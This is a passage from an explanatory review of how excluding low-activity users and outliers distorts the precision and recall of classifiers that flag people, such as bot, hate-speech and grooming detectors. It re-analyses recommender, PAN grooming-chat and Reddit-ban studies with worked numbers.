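Several newer algorithms did not gain consistently. MultiVAE lost more than 20% at a minimum of 5 and about half at 50, while DiffRec gained 25% at 5 but lost 80% at 100. On MovieLens, nine of the eleven algorithms scored lower at a minimum of 100 than with no minimum. Less training data may explain some of these losses.

One of the eleven algorithms picks items at random and can't learn anything, yet its MovieLens score rose from 0.0002 with no minimum to 0.0011 with a minimum of 100. Users with long histories have more items in the test set, so a random pick is more likely to match one. A random baseline is an easy check for classifiers too. If a program flags people at random, its expected precision equals the base rate, so an exclusion can raise it only by changing who is in the test.

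### Can the unpruned tests be trusted?

Winter then tested the models trained on pruned data against test sets drawn from the unpruned data. User KNN, which had ranked first at every minimum on three of the datasets, now ranked sixth or lower in 12 of the 25 combinations of dataset and minimum. SimpleX, a newer algorithm, ranked first on those three datasets. The scores of four of the traditional algorithms fell by 95% on average. Winter concludes that pruning can inflate scores and that newer algorithms handle inactive users better.

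The changes are too large for this explanation to be convincing. At a minimum of 5, Gowalla still has 98% of its interactions, so a test that includes the other 2% should give nearly the same result. But User KNN's score fell by 94%, from 0.052 to 0.003. On the Amazon toys data, where the test was also supposed to be harder, SimpleX's score rose more than a thousandfold, from 0.0004 to 0.49.

The results also depend heavily on which software ran the algorithm. Winter ran five algorithms in the LensKit library and six in RecBole. All five in LensKit collapsed, including one that recommends the most popular items. None of the six in RecBole collapsed like this at a minimum of 5, and three of them scored far higher than before. Winter classes one of those three, BPR, as traditional, so the split in results follows the software more closely than the age of the algorithm. The most likely cause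 is a mistake in how the test sets were built or passed to the two libraries, though we can't tell from the scores alone where it happened. On the unpruned toys data, the appendix also lists recall values identical to the precision values for every algorithm and minimum, which suggests that one table was pasted over the other.

Even without a mistake, the design has a problem because users below the minimum were missing from the training data entirely, so an algorithm that builds user profiles from that data had no profile for them. The unpruned test therefore measured performance on users with no history, although the question was about users with a short one. Mancino and colleagues explain that most recommender studies avoid this by testing only users who also appear in the training data. A user-level classifier, by contrast, can read a test user's messages, however few, without having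 seen that user before.

Winter's counts of excluded users and the result for random picks are still useful, but the apparent loss of the advantage on unpruned tests is weak evidence about classifiers. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) gives a sounder argument for testing on everyone. It argues that changing the test set creates a new evaluation, and that the stronger the filtering, the less general the claims the results can support.

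### From recommendations to precision and recall

Neither nDCG nor rating error can be converted into a classifier's precision or recall. A less accurate score changes a decision only if it moves a person across the flagging threshold. An error of 1.03 instead of 0.84 might change many decisions or almost none, depending on how many people score close to that threshold.

In recommender studies, precision and recall describe a list of items. Precision is the share of the ten recommended items that the user chose, so someone with two items in the test set can't score above 0.2, even if both are recommended. In Winter's pruned MovieLens tests, raising the minimum from 0 to 100 increased User KNN's precision from 0.016 to 0.025 but cut its recall from 0.084 to 0.025. At least part of this is arithmetic. When people have more items in the test set, ten recommendations are likely to match more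 of them but can cover only a small share. A user-level classifier, by contrast, has one right answer per person, no matter how many messages that person wrote.

Recommender research gives reason to expect worse predictions for people with little data. Finding out how much worse requires testing a classifier.

### How much data classifiers need

Few studies test how a classifier of people performs with different amounts of data about each person. Of the three below, two are about bots, one is about people who comment on science or conspiracy videos, and none is about grooming or abuse.

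Ng, Dawn Robertson and Kathleen Carley studied BotHunter, which estimates the probability that a Twitter account is automated (Ng 2022, *Stabilizing a Supervised Bot Detection Algorithm*). They collected 150 days of data on 5,000 accounts and tracked how the estimates changed as tweets accumulated. After about 400 tweets or 100 days, the changes were negligible. For researchers who can't collect that much data, Ng recommends at least 40 tweets or 20 days for a consistent probability, and 20 tweets or 10 days for a consistent label of bot or human.

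The label needs less data because it changes only when the probability crosses a threshold, which Ng suggests setting at 0.70. An account at 0.95 can fall a long way without changing its label, while an account at 0.68 might change labels with the next few tweets. Any single minimum will therefore be higher than necessary for clear cases and too low for some borderline ones.

These numbers measure consistency, not accuracy. A program that labels every account human would be perfectly consistent but would still miss every bot. A change of label may not be a mistake, since Ng suspects that accounts whose labels change repeatedly are run partly by people and partly by software. The study required 150 days of data, so it can't show how BotHunter handles accounts that disappear after a week. Still, this kind of test is a good first step because a team can run it without knowing the correct labels.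 If a classifier keeps changing its labels for the same people when it has fewer than 20 messages from each, it probably isn't reliable with that little data.

In *Users Polarization on Facebook and Youtube*, Bessi, Zollo and colleagues (2016) tested how well people's first n comments predict whether they will comment almost entirely on science videos, almost entirely on conspiracy videos, or on a mixture. For each platform, they used 400 people from each group, all with at least 100 comments. Precision, recall and accuracy all rose with n, and accuracy passed 0.80 for every group at 50 comments, the number they suggest as a reasonable compromise.

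Part of that rise comes from the method itself, because both the prediction and the right answer are based on how a person divided their comments between the two kinds of video. As n grows, the prediction uses more of the comments that determine the answer, so it would improve even if people's early comments didn't help predict their later ones. Moderators or the police usually decide who is labeled a groomer, so a grooming classifier's curve might level off much earlier, or at a much lower accuracy.

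The equal group sizes also raise precision for the rarest group. In the Facebook tests, people with mixed interests made up a third of the sample, and the classifier identified them with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.70. But only 6.4% of all the Facebook users in the data had mixed interests. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision at that base rate would be about 0.55. The 6.4% also depends on how often people comment. Someone who comments only once always counts as devoted to one side, so a minimum may be necessary for the labels as well as for the predictions.

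A more recent study, *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), compared accounts that already differed in activity instead of shortening long histories. It divided 730 test accounts into four groups by number of posts, and tested one classifier that used post content, one that used account behavior, and one that used both. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing would give 0.5.

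| Activity | Content | Behavior | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.966 |
| Second quarter | 0.845 | 0.983 | 0.984 |
| Third quarter | 0.909 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

All three classifiers did worst on the least active of these three groups. In the most active quarter, the content classifier's result fell back to 0.838, but with about 180 accounts in each group, that drop could be due to chance.

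The behavior classifier did better on the least active accounts than the content classifier did on any group. A minimum chosen to suit the content classifier could therefore exclude many accounts that the behavior classifier handles well. Before excluding users with little data, a team should check whether it has other evidence about them, such as the account's age or usual hours of activity.

But the difference between 0.957 and 0.996 is larger than it looks, because the behavior classifier ranks a human above a bot about ten times as often in the lowest quarter (4.3% of pairs) as in the third (0.4%). Bots made up 39% to 47% of each group. On a platform where bots are rare, that difference in ranking errors could greatly reduce precision. The lowest quarter is also too broad a group for choosing a minimum, but it contains only 183 accounts, about 86 of them bots, so dividing it into five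 narrower bands would leave about 17 bots in each.

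## Deciding what to do with outliers

Outlier rules exclude people whose data look unusual. Unlike a minimum, which excludes people about whom a platform has little data, these rules exclude many people about whom it has a great deal. Three rules are especially common, and Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) used all three in a large experiment on data about people, reported in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*.

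### Three common rules

The three-standard-deviation rule treats a user as an outlier if their value on one feature, such as messages sent per day, is more than three standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around the mean. Extreme values raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so outliers can push the cut-off high enough that the rule misses them. If a tenth of all accounts are bots that send 1,000 messages a day and everyone else sends almost none, the mean is about 100 and the standard deviation about 300. The cut-off is then about 1,000, so the rule may miss every bot.

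The interquartile rule sorts users by a measure such as messages per day and finds the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up. The difference between these two values is the interquartile range. A user is an outlier if their value is more than 1.5 times this range above the upper value or below the lower one. If the two values are 2 and 10 messages a day, the range is 8 and the upper limit is 22. The lower limit is −10, so nobody can be an outlier for sending too few messages.

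With bell-shaped data, the standard-deviation rule flags about 0.3% of users and the interquartile rule about 0.7%. Online activity is rarely bell-shaped. In an exponential distribution, where most people do little and a few do a lot, the rules flag 1.8% and 4.8%. The share of users flagged also grows with the number of features, because each rule applies to one feature at a time. If a team applies the interquartile rule to 20 independent features like this and deletes anyone who is an outlier on any of them, it will delete 63% of users.

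An isolation forest uses all the features together. As *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) explains, the algorithm splits the data at a random value of a random feature, keeps splitting the resulting parts, and counts the splits needed to separate each point from the rest. A user in a sparse region is separated after a few splits, so a low average count over many random trees indicates an outlier.

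These counts only rank users from most to least unusual. The number of users labeled as outliers depends on a setting called contamination, which the software library scikit-learn defines as the proportion of outliers in the data. If a team sets it to 0.01, the forest labels about 1% of users as outliers, however many errors the data contain. The true proportion is usually unknown, and estimating it requires someone to label part of the data.

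Even a carefully chosen threshold can perform badly. *Lost in Permissions* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 apps, planted artificial outliers in its data and used them to select the threshold. Its isolation forest caught 79% of the planted outliers but also flagged 39% of the other apps. If 1% of apps were true outliers, about 98% of the apps it flagged would not be outliers.

### Errors, bots and unusual people

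An outlier may be a recording error, an automated account or an unusual but real person. The rules use only distance from other users, so they can't be used to tell these cases apart. Someone has to look at the flagged accounts, which isn't much work if there are 100 of them.

Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *reBandit*, found recording errors in data from an app for young adults who use cannabis. People spent an average of 244 seconds a day in the app, but a technical fault had produced readings as high as 67,000 seconds, or more than 18 hours. They capped evening use at 700 seconds, which changed 20 readings and removed nobody. Someone who really used the app for 15 minutes one evening would also have been cut to 700 seconds, but that is a small loss compared with deleting the person. (The same study did drop 28 of its 70 users for having too little data about their cannabis use.)

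Automated accounts are harder to deal with, partly because outlier rules can miss them. The scikit-learn guide *Novelty and Outlier Detection* warns that the available outlier detectors assume outliers lie in sparse regions and don't form a dense cluster. A rule based on such a detector may therefore miss a thousand nearly identical bots and flag one unusual person. If the team identifies the bots, whether they belong in the test depends on whether the platform will run the classifier on them.

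When an outlier is a real but unusual person, the data need no repair. The software in *Picket* (Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas, 2020) looks for inputs that a model gets wrong because the data are corrupted. It does not try to catch correctly recorded inputs that the model gets wrong because of its own limitations, and an evaluation should count those errors.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) goes further and recommends tests in which a system may make no errors of a given kind, even on outliers. The recommendation is for settings where tests are easy to repeat, and it applies only if the test data are good enough to rule out faulty records as the cause of a failure. Few harm-detection datasets would meet that condition, but checking the records of misclassified outliers is still better than deleting them all.

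### Harmful users are often outliers

Most people on a platform are not harmful, and those who are may behave in extreme ways. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 users are harmful, and a rule removes the 100 most unusual users, 40 of whom are harmful. The rule excludes only 1% of all users but a fifth of the harmful ones, before the team has tested anything.

If a team removes 40 of 200 harmful users as outliers and the classifier catches 120 of the remaining 160, the team will report a recall of 0.75. Recall over all 200 is 0.60 if the platform treats the removed users as safe, but 0.79 if it scores them and the classifier catches 38 of the 40.

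Harm can be this concentrated in real data. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) used an isolation forest to choose which events on a security platform to analyze further. In its historical data, the most unusual 2.5% of events included 40% of the malicious ones, and the most unusual 20% included all of them. A team that used the same forest to remove outliers, with contamination set to 0.025, would have deleted 40% of the malicious events.

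*Leveraging Ensemble-Based Semi-Supervised Learning for Illicit Account Detection in Ethereum DeFi Transactions* (2024) also treats outliers as suspicious. It ran an isolation forest on unlabeled cryptocurrency accounts and added the most unusual 0.5% to the training data as examples of illicit accounts. This carries its own risk, because unusual accounts are not necessarily illicit, and those labels would be unsuitable for a test set.

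A team that removes outliers from its training data can keep harmful users from making up most of the removals by fitting the outlier detector to each class separately. The Google Play study did this with its isolation forest, comparing each app only with others that had the same label. With contamination at 0.01, this approach would flag about two of the 200 harmful users in the example above instead of 40. It requires labels, so a team can't use it on new users whose class is unknown.

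### Removing outliers before the split

Outliers removed before the split are missing from the test set too. If a fifth of the 10,000 users were going into the test set, removing outliers first would reduce the number of harmful users in it from about 40 to about 32. The eight missing users are among the most extreme, and the platform will still have users like them.

It is better to split the data first, then calculate the means and quartiles or fit the isolation forest on the training users alone. The team can then remove or repair training data if that helps. It should use the same rule on the test users only to label them as usual or unusual, and then score all of them. In scikit-learn, "fit" learns the rule from training data and "predict" sorts new observations into inliers and outliers. The team should choose the rule before it sees the test results, and it can report precision and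 recall separately for usual and unusual users.

In *The Invariant Ground Truth of Affect*, Makantasis, Pinitas and colleagues (2022) removed people before testing, and the effect was large. Fifty people played three shooting games and rated how intense each moment felt. The classifier had to predict which of two moments a player had rated higher, so guessing would be right half the time. For each person, the researchers checked which features of the game footage rose or fell with the ratings. An outlier detector then removed people whose patterns differed from the majority's, 16 from each of two games and eight from the third.

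For the players who remained, a classifier that used only the most consistent features had an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.82, depending on the game. Another classifier, trained and tested only on the players removed, had an accuracy of 0.53 to 0.55. Equally small random samples of the remaining players gave 0.62 to 0.76, so the small number of players removed doesn't explain the lower accuracy.

Makantasis and colleagues conclude that the people removed were inconsistent, but those people may also have found different things exciting than the other players did. Either way, the detector requires a person's ratings, so it can't identify in advance which new players the classifier will fail for. In the game where accuracy was 0.82, accuracy over all 50 people would be about 0.72 if the classifier did no better than chance on the 16 removed. Makantasis and colleagues acknowledge that removing people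 makes the data less representative and plan to try grouping similar people instead.

### What happened when researchers repaired outliers automatically

Guha and colleagues tested automated cleaning on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They trained and evaluated 26,400 models, some on the original data and some on cleaned data. They replaced outliers with the feature's mean, median or most common value and kept everyone in the data, so each comparison covered the same people before and after cleaning.

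Cleaning outliers reduced accuracy in nearly half of the cases. Guha and colleagues write in their abstract that automated cleaning is unlikely to worsen accuracy, but that finding also covers missing values and wrong labels. They think the outlier rules wrongly flagged many correct records. If so, the cleaning replaced real information about people with an average.

They also measured fairness, mainly as the gap in precision or recall between a privileged group and a disadvantaged one. Cleaning outliers made no significant difference to fairness in roughly 50% to 60% of cases, but when it did, it usually made fairness worse. For groups defined by a single trait, such as sex, the gap in recall widened in 48.7% of cases and narrowed in 3.7%. The exception was the gap in precision for groups defined by two traits, such as Black women and white men, which narrowed slightly more often than it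 widened.

The interquartile rule worsened fairness in 42% of cases, the isolation forest in 35%, and the three-standard-deviation rule in 28%.

This is good evidence against cleaning outliers automatically and assuming it helps. It is weaker evidence about deleting people, which Guha and colleagues did not test. Deletion might have raised the reported accuracy by removing people who are hard to classify from the test. None of the five datasets concerned abuse or grooming, and in all of them the positive class was a desirable outcome for the person, such as being judged creditworthy. Low recall in these datasets means people miss out on something they should have received, whereas in harm detection it means harmful users go unnoticed.

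### Do outlier detectors flag some groups more than others?

Guha and colleagues did not find that outliers generally belonged to disadvantaged groups. The results varied with the dataset, the rule and the definition of the group, and a difference often appeared under one rule but not another. Because nobody knew which records were actually wrong, these results don't prove that the rules treat groups equally. The rules may have been better at detecting errors in some groups than in others.

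Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, avoided this problem by simulating the data. They created two groups of 1,000 people with the same proportion of true outliers, then removed people at random from one group. As that group shrank, the isolation forest flagged more and more of its ordinary members, because points in a thinly populated region, even ordinary ones, take fewer splits to isolate.

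Another detector, local outlier factor, made the opposite mistake. It compares the density around each point with the density around its neighbors. When true outliers were clustered together, it flagged fewer people in the smaller group and wrongly flagged more in the larger one. Ding and colleagues also show mathematically that these differences can appear between equally large groups if one is naturally more spread out, so correcting a biased sample would not always solve the problem. They mention a 2011 dispute in which Google and Facebook tried to block users with uncommon names, which may have discriminated against people with African first names.

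These findings are compatible, because the simulations show that a detector can flag one group too often, and the real datasets show that this doesn't always happen and that the affected group isn't always the same. On a mostly English-speaking platform, people who write in another language are an obvious group to check, since they may lie far from everyone else on any feature based on words.

Checking one trait at a time may not be enough. In *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection*, Davidson and Ravi give an example with eight people, where a rule flags two married men and two unmarried women as outliers but not two unmarried men and two married women. Half of each group is male and half is married, so neither trait seems to matter on its own, but the rule has flagged every married man and every unmarried woman, and nobody else.

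Davidson and Ravi propose an automated search for such combinations of traits, but leave it to a person to judge whether a pattern is unfair. Ten yes-or-no traits have 1,023 possible subsets, so a search will probably find some that stand out by chance, especially among only 100 outliers.

### When a few users write most of the data

Keeping extreme users can also make a score misleading. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) examined a popular collection of tweets in which two users had written 65% of the hateful ones. A program that only recognized those two users' tweets could reach an F1 of 87% without learning anything about hate speech in general.

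Two published systems had an F1 above 90% on these tweets, partly because of mistakes made before the split. One system had built its features from training and test tweets together, and the other had copied hateful tweets before splitting, so copies of the same tweet could land on both sides. Once Arango and colleagues fixed these mistakes, F1 averaged over the classes was 73% for one system and 80% for the other. When they also kept each user's tweets on one side of the split and counted all hateful tweets as one class, the averages fell to 44% and 35%, and the systems found 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

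Deleting the two users would have removed most of the hateful examples. Arango and colleagues instead capped each user at 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets by other users from a second collection. They trained both systems on the new data and tested them on a third collection. F1 for hateful tweets rose from 21% to 53% for one system and from 22% to 62% for the other, although the new training set was half as large.

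This improvement is less impressive than it looks. About 42% of the tweets in the third collection were hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 59%. Both systems flagged far more tweets than before, and precision fell from 69% to 45% for one and from 60% to 48% for the other. The new training set also had a larger share of hateful tweets, which may explain much of the change. F1 averaged over both classes rose only from 47% to 52% for one system and 54% for the other. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the limit from that of adding new people.

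The evidence that prolific users inflated the original scores is much stronger than the evidence for a limit of 250. This problem affects a user-level classifier less if the test counts each person once and all of a person's messages are in either the training set or the test set. But one person may have several accounts, and a few prolific offenders may supply most of the training examples. Roblox's Sentinel, for example, would be better at catching people who write like the offenders in its stored examples than people who don't.

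### Alternatives to deletion

If a value is wrong, it is best to recover the correct one from the original logs. If that is impossible, the team can cap the value, as Ghosh and colleagues did. Suppose someone uses an app for 200 seconds on each of ten evenings, but a fault records one evening as 20,000 seconds. The recorded average is 2,180 seconds, and capping values at 700 seconds lowers it to 250.

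A cap can also hide harm. If a spammer sends 2,000 friend requests a day and the cap is 100, the spammer looks the same as an enthusiastic newcomer who sends 100. Adding a feature that records whether a value was capped would preserve some of the difference. Guha and colleagues found something similar with missing categories, such as an unknown occupation. Marking them as missing improved fairness more often than filling in the most common category, probably because a model can learn from which values are missing. The cap should be set using the training data, and the platform has to apply the same cap when it uses the classifier.

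Robust methods reduce the influence of extreme values without changing the records. In the example above, the median is 200 seconds with or without the fault. Decision trees are insensitive to extreme inputs because they use only the order of a feature's values. But robustness is a drawback when the extreme values are the evidence. Sentinel, for example, relies on a few high risk scores, which a median would ignore.

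Limiting the number of posts per user makes sense in training, where it prevents a few people from dominating the data, but it makes less sense in testing if the classifier will read full histories when in use. A random sample of 250 messages from a history of 10,000 would miss a single alarming message 97.5% of the time.

Another approach is to train the classifier without the cases it handles worst. *A data driven trimming procedure for robust classification* (2017) defines outliers by how badly a classifier handles them, and jointly chooses the classifier and how much data to remove. It notes that researchers often remove outliers without saying much about how they chose them or how removing them affected performance. Its mathematical guarantee applies to the error on the remaining data, so the classifier still needs to be tested on everyone. Using the same procedure to remove test users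 would be circular. If a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 test users wrong and the team removes the 5% it handled worst, its score will be perfect.

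## Following the exclusions in harm-detection datasets

Much of the research on detecting groomers uses chats from a 2012 competition held by PAN, which organizes text analysis contests. Several teams removed most of the chats before testing their classifiers, and they published enough counts to calculate how this changed the scores. A study of who left Reddit after a mass ban also gives a count at nearly every step.

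The groomers' chats came from Perverted Justice, a group whose volunteers posed as children in chat rooms to help the authorities convict offenders. Its archive, *Perverted Justice Chatlogs*, contains 614 chats, each between a convicted offender and an adult decoy. PAN took the ordinary chats, some of them sexual conversations between consenting adults, from IRC channels and from Omegle, a site that paired strangers. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) explains that PAN's organizers split a chat wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes and meant to leave out any piece with more than 150 messages. Each piece counts as a separate conversation, so a groomer who chatted with a decoy for weeks appears in many short conversations.

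### Six messages per person

In *Sexual predator detection in chats with chained classifiers*, Escalante, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2013) first removed conversations that had only one participant, fewer than six messages from each participant, or long strings of unrecognized characters. They did this to reduce noise and make the dataset small enough to work with. They then combined each user's messages in order, divided them into three equal parts, and trained a classifier on each part, passing the output of one classifier to the next.

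| Test data | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 155,129 | 15,330 | 90% |
| Users | 218,702 | 25,120 | 89% |
| Predators | 254 | 222 | 13% |
| Base rate | 0.12% | 0.88% | |

The filter applied to conversations, so users disappeared only if all their conversations failed it. Predators were much more likely than other users to have at least one that passed. *A Novel Way of Identifying Cyber Predators* (Liu, Suen and Ormandjieva, 2017) reports 3,684 conversations involving predators in the test data, or about 15 for each predator. These conversations also tended to be longer, with 59% in the shortest of six length bands, compared with 79% of ordinary conversations.

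Escalante and colleagues acknowledge that the filter removed a few predators, but believe there was too little information to recognize them. They may be right, since nobody can identify a groomer from "hi" and "how are you". But the 32 who were removed are still groomers, and if a platform never flags them, its recall over all predators can't exceed 222/254, or 87.4%.

The change in base rate has a larger effect on precision. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1% before and after the filter. Among all 218,702 users, it would flag about 203 predators and 218 other people, for a precision of 0.48. Among the 25,120 who remain after the filter, it would flag about 178 predators and 25 other people, for a precision of 0.88.

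Whether 0.88 is misleading depends on how the platform uses the classifier. If the platform applies the same filter and treats everyone it excludes as safe, precision will be 0.88, but recall will be 178/254, or 0.70. If it runs the classifier on everyone, precision will be 0.48, or lower if the classifier does worse on people who have written only a few messages.

### 254 predators or 222?

In their final comparison, Escalante and colleagues report an F1 of 79.0% and an F0.5, which gives more weight to precision, of 89.1%. Together, these imply a precision of about 97.5% and a recall of about 66%. Escalante and colleagues don't say whether the recall is based on all 254 predators (about 169 identified) or on the 222 who passed the filter (about 147).

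For the competition, PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012) told entrants that it would calculate precision and recall "over all persons involved", so a predator whom a team filtered out still counted as missed. The winning entry, by the same five researchers as the 2013 paper, flagged 204 people and correctly identified 200 of the 254 predators, for an official recall of 78.7%.

The winners had also filtered their data, and the counts that Liu and colleagues reprint for their training set are identical to those in the 2013 paper. If the winners used the same filter on the test set, they could have reported a recall of 200/222, or 90.1%, for the same flags.

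Escalante and colleagues compare their new method with the official results and conclude that it would have come third by F0.5. This is correct if they calculated recall over all 254 predators. If they used only 222, recall over all 254 would be 58%, F0.5 would be 85.8%, and the method would have come sixth. They may well have used 254, because a comparison with official scores makes sense only with the official total, but a reader can't confirm it.

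Their classifier made so few false flags that the base rate matters less than in the example above. If it had the same error rates on all users, its precision would fall from 0.975 to about 0.84.

Liu and colleagues used a different filter, which kept 215 of the 254 predators, but they still calculated recall over all 254. Their classifier found 206, so they reported a recall of 81.1%. Dividing by 215 would have given 95.8%. By their published counts, the filter removed 15% of predators and only about 0.2% of other users, which slightly lowered the base rate. The overall removal rate was also about 0.2%, so that figure alone would not show how many predators were removed.

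Even the totals before filtering can differ. Liu and colleagues count 142 predators in the original training data, while Escalante and colleagues count 148.

### Filtered chats in later research

The winning team's filtered data became a separate dataset called VTPAN. Vogt and colleagues list three papers from 2016 to 2018 that used it, and they used it themselves to compare their classifiers with earlier ones. They see one benefit in the filter, which removes many short pieces of groomers' chats that contain nothing suspicious but still carry the grooming label. This is a good argument for the filter when a classifier labels conversations, but a weaker one when it labels users, because a person who grooms children belongs in the positive class even if some of their conversations are harmless.

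VTPAN can't show how early a classifier would catch a groomer, because its conversations are short pieces in no particular order. Vogt and colleagues therefore built another dataset, PANC, from 497 complete chats involving groomers and the ordinary conversations in the PAN data. Of the roughly 216,000 ordinary conversations, they kept only the approximately 29,000 that had exactly two writers and between 6 and 150 messages.

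Vogt and colleagues also cut the groomers' chats into pieces to measure precision. These pieces made up 10.8% of the conversations in the test set, compared with 2.6% in the original PAN data. Their best classifier had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96. If its error rates stayed the same, its precision at the original 2.6% share would be about 0.50. They warn that PANC can't show a classifier's true accuracy on whole chats and don't consider their classifiers ready for use.

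In 2025, *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* tested a newer classifier on PANC. The classifier processes a chat one message at a time and is designed to raise an alarm when the groomer introduces sexual topics or tries to arrange a meeting. Testing this requires a label for every message, and only 155 of the 497 groomers' chats have them. This left 69 of the 199 groomers' chats in PANC's test set available for the evaluation.

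The researchers ran the test once with all 11,733 ordinary chats and once with a random sample of 690. Precision was 0.475 in the first test and 0.819 in the second, though the classifier was the same and its recall was 0.983 both times. The published scores fit these counts:

| | All ordinary chats | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats tested | 11,733 | 690 |
| False alarms in ordinary chats | 56 | 4 |
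| Groomers' chats with an alarm at a risky message | 59 | 59 |
| Groomers' chats with an alarm too early | 9 | 9 |
| Groomers' chats with no alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.475 | 0.819 |

The random sample changed only the number of ordinary chats that could cause a false alarm. The paper reports both results, so readers can see the effect. The 0.819 result on its own describes performance on a platform where one chat in 11 involves a groomer.

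The recall figure, 59/60, also excludes nine chats in which the alarm came too early, because those alarms count as false positives but not as misses. The classifier raised a well-timed alarm in 59 of all 69 groomers' chats, or 85.5%, which the paper reports separately. If early alarms count as successes, the classifier caught 68 of the 69.

A more serious problem is that the ordinary chats averaged 36 messages and the groomers' chats 2,050. The classifier can raise an alarm at any message, so a false alarm is less likely in a short chat. The 56 false alarms occurred in about 422,000 messages, or one in every 7,500. At that rate, about 24% of harmless chats as long as the groomers' would set off an alarm, compared with 0.5% of the ordinary chats in the test. The 24% is a rough estimate because the rate probably isn't constant.

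The limit of 150 messages per ordinary conversation makes this hard to check. Two friends who chat all evening without a long pause would exceed it. Vogt and colleagues also point out that the ordinary chats include few close relationships, since most of the personal ones are between strangers on Omegle. A platform that scanned private messages would encounter many long, affectionate and harmless chats, and PANC contains almost none to test a classifier on.

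*Toward Integrated Solutions* (An, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on online grooming up to December 2025. It concludes that machine-learning models depend on the quality of their data and that standard measures of accuracy work poorly when one class is rare.

### Offenders missing from the chats

Putting the 32 predators back into the test would not make it representative of all groomers, because many kinds of offender were never in the PAN data. Lykousas and Patsakis (2020), in *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, point out that the adult decoys couldn't agree to send pictures or appear on camera. Offenders who want these things quickly tend to invest little time in one child and move on if they don't get them, and according to Lykousas and Patsakis, the decoy chats contain hardly any such offenders.

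A minimum number of messages would make this gap worse, because an offender who moves on quickly is likely to write only a few messages to each child. Nobody knows how many real groomers behave this way, but suppose, for illustration, that a third do, and that a classifier catches 20% of them and 80% of the others. Its recall over all groomers would be 60%, but a test on decoy chats would give a figure close to 80%.

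The decoy chats also lack the forceful persuasion and extortion found in cases with real children, according to research cited by Vogt and colleagues. They know of only one study that used chats with actual victims, from the children's game MovieStarPlanet, and its data aren't public. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) notes that the language differs depending on whether the groomer is talking to a real victim, a police officer or a decoy, and that current models don't measure or adjust for these differences.

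A classifier could also look better than it is by recognizing which website a chat came from. The groomers' chats and the ordinary chats come from different sites, and Lykousas and Patsakis note that PAN didn't remove features typical of each site. Adding back the short conversations would not fix this.

### Who left Reddit after the ban

In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 communities in response to hateful and toxic speech. Tessa and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which members of 15 of these communities would stop commenting on Reddit altogether. The class sought is therefore people who left, who were not necessarily the most harmful members. The researchers lost users at three steps:

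| Step | Users left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Commented in the 15 communities in the seven months before the ban | about 194,000 | |
| Commented every month and did not appear to be a bot | 16,828 | about 177,000 |
| Had commented elsewhere on Reddit | 16,540 | 288 |
| Was not an outlier | 16,243 | 297 |

The first step removed 91% of users, who had written almost three quarters of the comments in the banned communities. The monthly rule came from an earlier study of how the ban changed people's activity, where it made sense because regular commenters give a clearer comparison of before and after. It is an odd way to set a minimum amount of data, because it keeps a user who wrote only seven comments, one a month, and removes a user who wrote a thousand but none in February.

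The rule also removes people who joined a community after the first month and people who had drifted away before the ban. The classifiers' most informative feature was whether a person's commenting in other communities was rising or falling, so some of the people who had drifted away might have been easy to predict.

The second step removed only 288 users, but all of them may have been people who left Reddit. Tessa and colleagues describe them as having no activity outside the 15 banned communities. If that includes the months after the ban, all 288 had stopped commenting on Reddit. The final data contain 2,428 people who left, so this step would have removed more than a tenth of the class that the classifier was built to find. It would also have used information from after the ban, which nobody has when making a prediction.

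For the last step, Tessa and colleagues used an isolation forest to find outliers before splitting the data. They checked the 297 outliers by hand, found that they had extremely low activity, and took this as support for removing them. The outlier rule therefore acted as a second minimum activity requirement.

### What the score of 0.914 means

The best classifier had a micro F1 of 0.914. When every user gets exactly one label, micro F1 over both classes equals plain accuracy, so it has the same weakness described earlier. Only 14.9% of users left, so predicting that everyone would stay would score 0.851. For the users who left, the classifier had a precision of 0.66, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.695.

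The score may also be partly due to luck. Tessa and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.719 to 0.891 from repeated tests within the training data, and the final score is above that range.

They then divided the users into five groups by number of comments before the ban, and trained and tested a separate classifier on each. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows the accuracy of predicting that everyone stays.

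| Comments | Share who left | F1 for leavers | Accuracy | Accuracy if everyone stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 or fewer | 24% | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 56 to 156 | 14% | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 157 to 334 | 13% | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 335 to 731 | 12% | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| More than 731 | 11% | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that their approach classifies users with low activity accurately and does worse on the most active. It clearly does worse on the most active, since the classifier for that group was much less accurate than predicting that everyone stays. But the claim about users with low activity is doubtful, because the classifiers for the two least active groups were only about one percentage point more accurate than that prediction.

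Each of these classifiers learned from a fifth of the data, so the table doesn't show how the main classifier performed on each group. It does show that the least active group left at more than twice the rate of the most active, and even the least active people in the table had commented every month.

### How much did the removals change the score?

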